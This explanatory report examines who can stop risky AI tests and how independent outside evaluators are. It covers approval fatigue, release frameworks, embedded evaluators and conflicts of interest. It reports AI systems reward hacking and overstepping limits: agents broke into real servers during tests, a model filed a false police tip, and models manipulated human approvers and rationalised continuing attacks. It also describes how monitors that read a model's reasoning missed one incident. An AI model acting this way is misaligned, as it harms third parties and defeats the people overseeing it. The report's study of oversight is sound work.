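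## Who can stop a risky test inside an AI company, and what do they stand to lose?

The NRC could make a plant's owner fix its defences because no American nuclear plant may run without the agency's licence. No American agency licenses AI models. In 2026, the power to stop a risky test therefore lies mostly with staff at the company running it and, once a product is on sale, with the people who use it. Five kinds of people act as overseers:

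| Overseer | What they gain by continuing | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer running an evaluation | A result in time for the release decision | The full log, if they read it during the run | That run |
| Researcher running a training experiment | A better score and no wasted computing time | Scores, samples of the model's work and automatic warnings | Their own experiment |
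| Team using an unreleased model | Faster work | Their own sessions | Their own sessions |
| Executive approving a release | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Summaries that other people write | The release, or all testing |
| User approving an agent's actions | A finished job with fewer interruptions | One proposed action at a time | That action, or the session |

The people who see the most detail have the least power to stop work, while the executive, who could stop everything, relies on summaries. Companies also publish much more about how executives approve a release than about whether an engineer needs permission to end a run, so outsiders often can't tell whether an engineer who is technically able to stop a run has the authority to do so.

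### Stopping a training run

A researcher who trains a model has a conflict of interest, because a fault in the training can make the results look better. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. Sometimes the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and its score goes up. A researcher whose reputation depends on that score has a reason not to check closely how the model earned it.

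In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't yet picked up these habits. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after someone had fixed them.

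During the freeze, Anthropic asked the people who had built the tasks to test and repair them. They knew the tasks best, but they were looking for mistakes in their own work, and Staw's experiment suggests that people find it hard to give up on something they chose. The company required every repaired task to pass a new review before it could return to training, so the builders didn't make the final decision.

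People with a stake in a training run do sometimes stop it. But these examples come from Anthropic's own account, and nobody outside the company can count the runs that should have been stopped but weren't.

### Using a model before its release

Employees often use a new model at work before the public can. The model saves them time, and if it goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on other people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. The employee who started the session may well not have known that other teams' work was at risk.

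In a risk document on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists several ways it monitors internal use, including informal monitoring by staff during ordinary work, automatic checks of coding sessions afterwards, and checks on proposed code changes. Informal monitoring depends on the same people who want the work finished. In August 2026 the company extended its automatic checks to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

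In a published *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) warn that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case when the developer writes its own. They also found that DeepMind hadn't explained which teams would use the model internally or who would oversee them.

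The warning applies to human oversight because a safety case for internal use depends partly on a judgement about how well colleagues would catch a misbehaving model. If the people making that judgement also want to use the model, they have a reason to rate that oversight too highly. Barrett and colleagues don't show that this happened at DeepMind, and they could criticise its argument only because DeepMind published it.

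### How often do users refuse an agent's request?

Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands and change files on a user's computer. Its original safeguard was to ask the user first. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct, but the company thinks many people approve them without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*.

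To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of *auto mode*, an automatic check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. The results work out like this:

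| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A human also reviewing every command would have caught only six more. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like the low-prevalence effect from the experiments on rare targets.

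Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a dangerous command. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also has data from real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

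Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, or they may disagree more often about how to do a job than about whether to run a command.

The user most obviously stands to lose time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when the work involves other teams. Many users have removed the safeguard without waiting for a replacement. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either switched off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests off.

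None of these figures separates a user's wish to finish from fatigue. An approver may also face pressure from the agent itself. According to KRDO, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research lab, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models with weakened safeguards used "social engineering" on a human approver while carrying out an unauthorised task. The institute reported no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had not seen such severe deception aimed at a real person without prompting before.

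Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, though the study suggests that these reviews will work better if they are rare than if reviewers get dozens of requests in an afternoon.

### Who makes the final decision about a release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections a model needs. They assign the decisions differently:

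| Framework | Final decision | Advice | Review or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal teams, with some outside review | Staff can report a breach anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the officer is involved |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or someone they designate | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Staff can raise concerns, and the board can reverse a decision |
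| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | An unspecified governance body | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | No appeal route in the framework |

At all three companies, the final decision belongs to people whose employer gains from a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of making sure the company follows its scaling policy. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understood the models as well as almost anyone, but he had a founder's stake in the company and helped lead the development of the models he was judging. Uber's head of operations had a similar double role.

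At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives advice and the company's leadership decides, but leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's risk thresholds.

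Anthropic has an unusual outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They can replace directors who take too many risks, but they have no power over individual tests, and replacing directors takes too long to stop a test that must end within days.

An employee's right to report a breach is also narrower than a right to appeal. Suppose the engineer thinks a release is reckless, but every required test has taken place and the executives have signed the right documents. The engineer has no breach to report. The engineer can still object, but the framework doesn't require the executives to refer the disagreement to anyone else.

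In clinical trials, the sponsor also makes the final decision despite having an interest in it, but the advice comes from outsiders who have seen evidence that the sponsor hasn't. An executive at an AI company usually gets advice from employees and can ask to see everything they have seen, which makes it easier to check their reasoning but also to argue with it.

There is a reasonable case for giving executives the decision. Someone has to weigh a small risk against the benefits of a model, including its use in defending against other people's AI systems, and an engineer who sees only one test can't do that. Courts and directors can also hold an executive to account in a way that they can't hold a junior employee. But the frameworks mostly cover decisions about releases and major changes in capability. They cover in much less detail what could go wrong during the tests that inform those decisions,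 and several of the failures of 2026 occurred during such tests.

### Who was watching when the models got out?

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

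OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

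Nobody who could have stopped the tests was watching closely enough to do so. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person reading the logs, or a monitor that could end a run, would have had far longer. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would checking every route to the internet before the tests began.

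When two organisations run a test together, each may assume that the other is monitoring it. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the machines had internet access. Either could have checked this and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. NASA and Boeing also shared responsibility for Starliner without being clear about who decided what.

In one case, the model itself apparently tried to end the exercise. Anthropic explained in September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A working way for a model to end a test and alert a person would be an easy safeguard to add, but it shouldn't be the only one. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from different points.

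### An investigation that changed its conclusion

At first, Anthropic investigated the incidents itself. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models had repeatedly said they believed they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements largely at face value.

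By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. To test this, its researchers took outputs that Claude Mythos 5 had received during the attack and showed each one to other copies of the model without the earlier context. Those copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The result resembles that of Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment, and both are reasons to give a warning sign to a reader who isn't already trying to finish the job.

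A second AI model used as that reader has no career to protect, but it doesn't guarantee a fresh view because a bad argument can mislead it. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions during a run reliably caught all the behaviours.

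The prospect of outside scrutiny also improved the search. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. These contained the fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and confidential information.

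Anthropic's first account was more favourable to its models than its second. The company says this was because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible because the more damaging analysis took weeks of experiments. A company with a stake in its model's reputation might also find the more favourable explanation easier to accept. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, whatever the reason for the first version.

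### Did a stake cause the failures?

The published accounts point to misconfiguration and missed signals, and don't show that anyone's stake in the tests caused the failures. Nobody has reported that an engineer saw a model attacking a real company and let the attack continue in order to meet a deadline. Anthropic's staff apparently didn't know there was anything to stop.

A stake could have mattered earlier, when the company decided how much to spend on monitoring and how many tests to run. Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and it checked only samples of most evaluations. Uber's managers made similar choices about supervising their drivers. But rapid growth can overwhelm a safety team even if its managers were willing to slow down, and the accounts don't describe anyone refusing a request for better monitoring because of its cost.

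Testers without a commercial stake can also lose control of a test. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It had no model to sell, but it still had its own reasons to want a result. CNN and The Indian Express also reported break-ins at real companies during tests of models from Meta and Google, which suggests that the whole industry had been trusting its test environments too much.

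### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes less serious cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed fee or access-token requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

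In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit it from submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had a chance to prevent the problem before the test began. After that, someone would have had to notice one form on one random page in an automated run.

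The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in their records, where the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, but only because a spam filter caught it. If a detective had received it, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. The people exposed to that risk, including the victim's family, had no part in deciding whether to run the test and couldn't have stopped it.

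A company may be tempted to delay an embarrassing report, as NASA's concern for Starliner's reputation helped to delay its declaration of a mishap. There is no comparable evidence about Anthropic's motives here. The company could probably have kept quiet, because the police hadn't noticed the tip, but it notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

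### Three researchers lose their jobs

An overseer can also lose their job. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, perhaps because of a legal duty or ordinary caution about personnel matters, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

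The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak, who had dealt with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say in their open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

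Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that, after losing their jobs, the researchers addressed a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that can halt a release. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it.

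Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect security details and trade secrets, and an employee who shares too much may be acting in good faith. The published evidence doesn't settle whether these three broke the rules. No one alleged that OpenAI fired them for stopping a test, so the case is only indirect evidence about what would happen to an engineer who stopped one.

But the uncertainty can also give the remaining staff a stake in letting a test go ahead. Suppose an engineer thinks a needless stop carries a 2% chance of costing them their job, and would count that loss as 200 units in the threshold formula. The expected loss is 4 units, the same as the bonus in the earlier example, and would by itself raise their threshold from 1% to about 5%. Being unsure what could get them fired is enough to create this stake, even if the engineer doesn't believe that OpenAI punishes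 dissent.

Legal protection covers only some of this risk. Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to specified people within the company. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR aren't clearly covered by either provision, so researchers whose jobs include such conversations have to rely on their employer's rules.

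### Anthropic pauses some of its own work

Companies sometimes pause risky work even when they have an interest in continuing it. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a monitor like the one for its evaluations, designed to avoid teaching models to evade it. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting human review or an updated monitor.

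The company had also slowed some of its work before it knew of the incidents. In April it began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

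This is evidence that a company with a stake doesn't always carry on. Anthropic gave up training time and postponed new features that could have earned it money. It may also have gained trust from customers, employees and regulators who value caution. A stake in the company's reputation can favour stopping, as can an overseer's fear of blame.

The summer pause is the weaker evidence, because by then break-ins at real organisations had made the danger hard to dispute, whereas the engineer on Thursday has only a strange address in a log. The April drive came before anyone at Anthropic knew of the break-ins, but it also protected the company's own models from theft, so Anthropic had a stake in it. Anthropic admits that the drive missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, where the break-ins happened.

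An executive deciding alone has a weak incentive to stop for long, because the company would bear most of the losses while competitors could cancel out much of the benefit. Anthropic distinguishes its own decisions to put safety ahead of speed from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says would need coordination between governments and companies.

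## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

Outside evaluators have no product to release, so they should find it easier than an executive to conclude that a company's tests are unsafe. But they need the company's permission to investigate, and until recently they mostly got brief access to a nearly finished model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) relied largely on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's staff could also test the model for ten business days. They then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

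In September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who work inside an AI company with almost the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Within a week Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedding.

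### What the evaluators got

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, were there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators for a pilot: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models.

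| Evaluator and host | What they examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Evaluators can talk freely only to employees on an approved list |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
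| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and reward hacking | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable to that. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part.

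Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a strange address in a log might well decide not to contact Apollo, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders.

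OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A pilot is a reasonable way to learn what could go wrong when outsiders handle a company's secrets. But OpenAI set the terms, and it had promised something broader two months earlier.

Money is a smaller problem in these agreements than access. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

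### Who decides what the public reads?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of whether an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

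Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible worry about a report on how to speed up AI research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what it had left out. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can see that METR and Anthropic disagreed but can't judge who was right.

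OpenAI's evaluators face similar limits. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if this affected its conclusions. Transluce is also banned from publishing results about internal models, which could matter more. The engineer's test involves an unreleased model, so even if Transluce found that such tests were leaking onto the internet, the public might not hear about it from Transluce.

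Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This right prevents a company from hiding the limits of an assessment and presenting it as a finding of no problems, but readers who learn that evidence is missing still don't know what it would have shown.

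Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay protects the public from attackers when the problem is a security hole, but it mainly protects the company when the problem is a badly run test, because readers will learn of the failure and the repair at the same time.

### A complaint is slower than a stop button

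If a Transluce evaluator sitting beside the engineer on Thursday afternoon thought the run should stop, Transluce's published terms would give the evaluator no authority to stop it. Under those terms, disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it an unredacted report. This gives Transluce real influence, because the committee can halt a release, but the committee probably wouldn't meet until after Friday's result was in.

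The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI, nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the board of the company, which has investors to satisfy. One of the other two is Zico Kolter, whom OpenAI named chair of the committee in 2024. The committee, which is the evaluators' last resort, is therefore more independent than OpenAI's executives but less so than a regulator.

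### The open letter and AEF-1

On 18 September, two months before OpenAI announced its pilot, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of research organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who could expect to benefit from better access. They set five conditions, which OpenAI's pilot meets only in part:

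| Condition | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|
| AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it and don't pay it according to its findings | Transluce takes no payment. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is less clear |
| Several organisations with different expertise take part and can explain where they disagree | OpenAI chose four, with different subjects |
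| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The redaction process has a time limit and serves only a few purposes, such as protecting security and privacy | Transluce has published its terms and can reach a board committee. OpenAI can ask to remove any non-public information |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's published terms include no such protection |
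| Access matches that of senior employees who do similar work, and includes private conversations with staff | Transluce says its access falls short of an employee's |

The letter also cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. It sets minimum operating conditions and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. METR and Transluce have used the standard, and Transluce plans to use it again for its work at OpenAI. The standard can expose a bad agreement, but the evaluators wrote it and complete the checklist themselves.

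### Shared money and shared careers

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funding and staff careers of the forum's 12 member organisations. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up organisations claiming to be independent evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, an AI standards group, previously advised OpenAI on policy and directed a charity's AI programme. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

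Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement in the oil industry. If investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the companies' inspectors, few people would be reassured by having the charity in between. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone having written a dishonest report. Under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it changes the outcome.

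His map of connections can't show how strongly the donors influence the evaluators, or in which direction. Someone who owns Anthropic shares and also donates to prevent AI disasters might welcome a lenient report or a harsh one. The evaluators' finances also differ. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from the charity Open Philanthropy in 2022, but that METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network.

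METR asks its staff to write down the details of a potential conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network of funders and thinks the network fails it.

### Does AEF-1 catch these conflicts?

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He replied in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company they founded and then evaluates it. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

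The checklist's wording on jobs supports him. It asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", which leaves out jobs that ended last month or may start next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

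AEF-1 also has a general rule that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Read generously, this covers a recent job, a pending offer and a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own published disclosures, so METR did tell its readers. But the rule lets evaluators decide what is relevant, and people are poor judges of their own conflicts. Adding two questions to the checklist, about past work and job talks, would fix most of this problem. Disclosure may still be too weak when an evaluator is negotiating a salary with the company under evaluation and could step aside instead.

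OpenAI's rules for its pilot include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". The cool off periods could help if they stop evaluators from moving straight into a job at the company.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. The wording supports him, since it refers only to "the system provider". The open letter's signatories go further and say that no leading AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. A competitor's stake might distort the result by making the evaluator too harsh.

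The same wording doesn't cover donors. A charity whose main donor owns shares in OpenAI could pay most of an evaluator's costs, and OpenAI would have no control over the evaluator. The general rule on disclosure might apply, but only if the evaluator knew about the shares and thought they mattered.

### The next invitation

An evaluator that takes no money still needs the company to let it back in. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be working on its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much to show it next time. A LessWrong post, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, puts the evaluators' position bluntly: "We are their subordinate and depend on access to their APIs." (An API is a connection through which outsiders use a company's models.)

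No checklist can remove this stake, because it comes from the company's freedom not to renew its agreement with the evaluator. The open letter calls for protection against lawsuits and lost funding but doesn't specifically mention a company's refusal to renew. The company wouldn't need to give a reason, and the evaluator could rarely prove that a critical report was the cause.

Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a company. METR published a report describing several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI then chose METR for its pilot and provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring. But this case doesn't show whether evaluators soften other reports to keep their access, because a softened report would look like an ordinary favourable one.

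### What nuclear inspectors can do that AI evaluators can't

Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedding evaluators comes from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, which has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They work at the plant every day, so they can notice a small leak or a careless habit that a visitor would miss. METR gained similar access by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it could study internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. In its earlier evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR mostly had to accept the company's answers.

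Working with a company's staff every day can make an evaluator less independent, because people who work together come to like and trust each other. In a study by Murrie and colleagues, forensic experts who had spent only 15 minutes with a lawyer scored offenders differently depending on which side they were working for, though hopes of more work may have contributed. An embedded evaluator spends weeks with the host's staff and may also hope to return.

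The NRC limits this danger by rotating its inspectors. Under a long-standing policy, an inspector can spend at most seven years at one plant, and then a newcomer has to learn how the plant works. The inspectors are government employees and can't own shares in the companies they inspect. The nuclear industry pays fees that cover most of the agency's budget, but no plant hires its own inspector.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff. Both groups often share a view of which risks matter, so they may also overlook the same ones. Rotating evaluators wouldn't help if the replacements had the same friends and opinions. A seven-year term limit would also make no difference, because AI evaluators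 currently leave after weeks or months.

The more important difference is that the inspectors don't need an invitation. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give them an office and immediate access, and forbid staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An inspector who finds something dangerous reports it to the NRC, which can order the plant to shut down. Apollo Research, by contrast, works from a list of employees OpenAI has approved.

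Even so, resident inspectors do not guarantee safety. Over several years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, while inspectors worked on site, leaking acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin inner lining. Plant workers discovered the hole in 2002. A few months earlier, NRC staff had worried about cracks in the same part of the reactor but let the owner postpone an inspection until February. The NRC had the power to stop the plant and owned no shares in it, but the agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

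### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues think embedding could make evaluation less independent by making a company's terms the norm. AI companies largely control what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Kalkar and colleagues also criticize evaluators for concentrating on catastrophic risks in new models and neglecting everyday harms where people use AI, such as in hiring. Even an honest evaluator could end up answering only the questions that interest developers.

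Paid evaluations have been compared to the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency wouldn't give a bank's securities the top grade, the bank could go to another. Shopping around can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a serious danger, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that consults all five and publishes only the most favourable report has a 41% chance of finding at least one that misses the danger.

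Their remedy is to make companies pay without letting them choose:

1. The law requires companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified and checks samples of their work.
3. A separately governed administrator picks an evaluator for each job and pays it from the fund.
4. The evaluator lists the evidence it needs before testing begins. If the company refuses to provide something, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.
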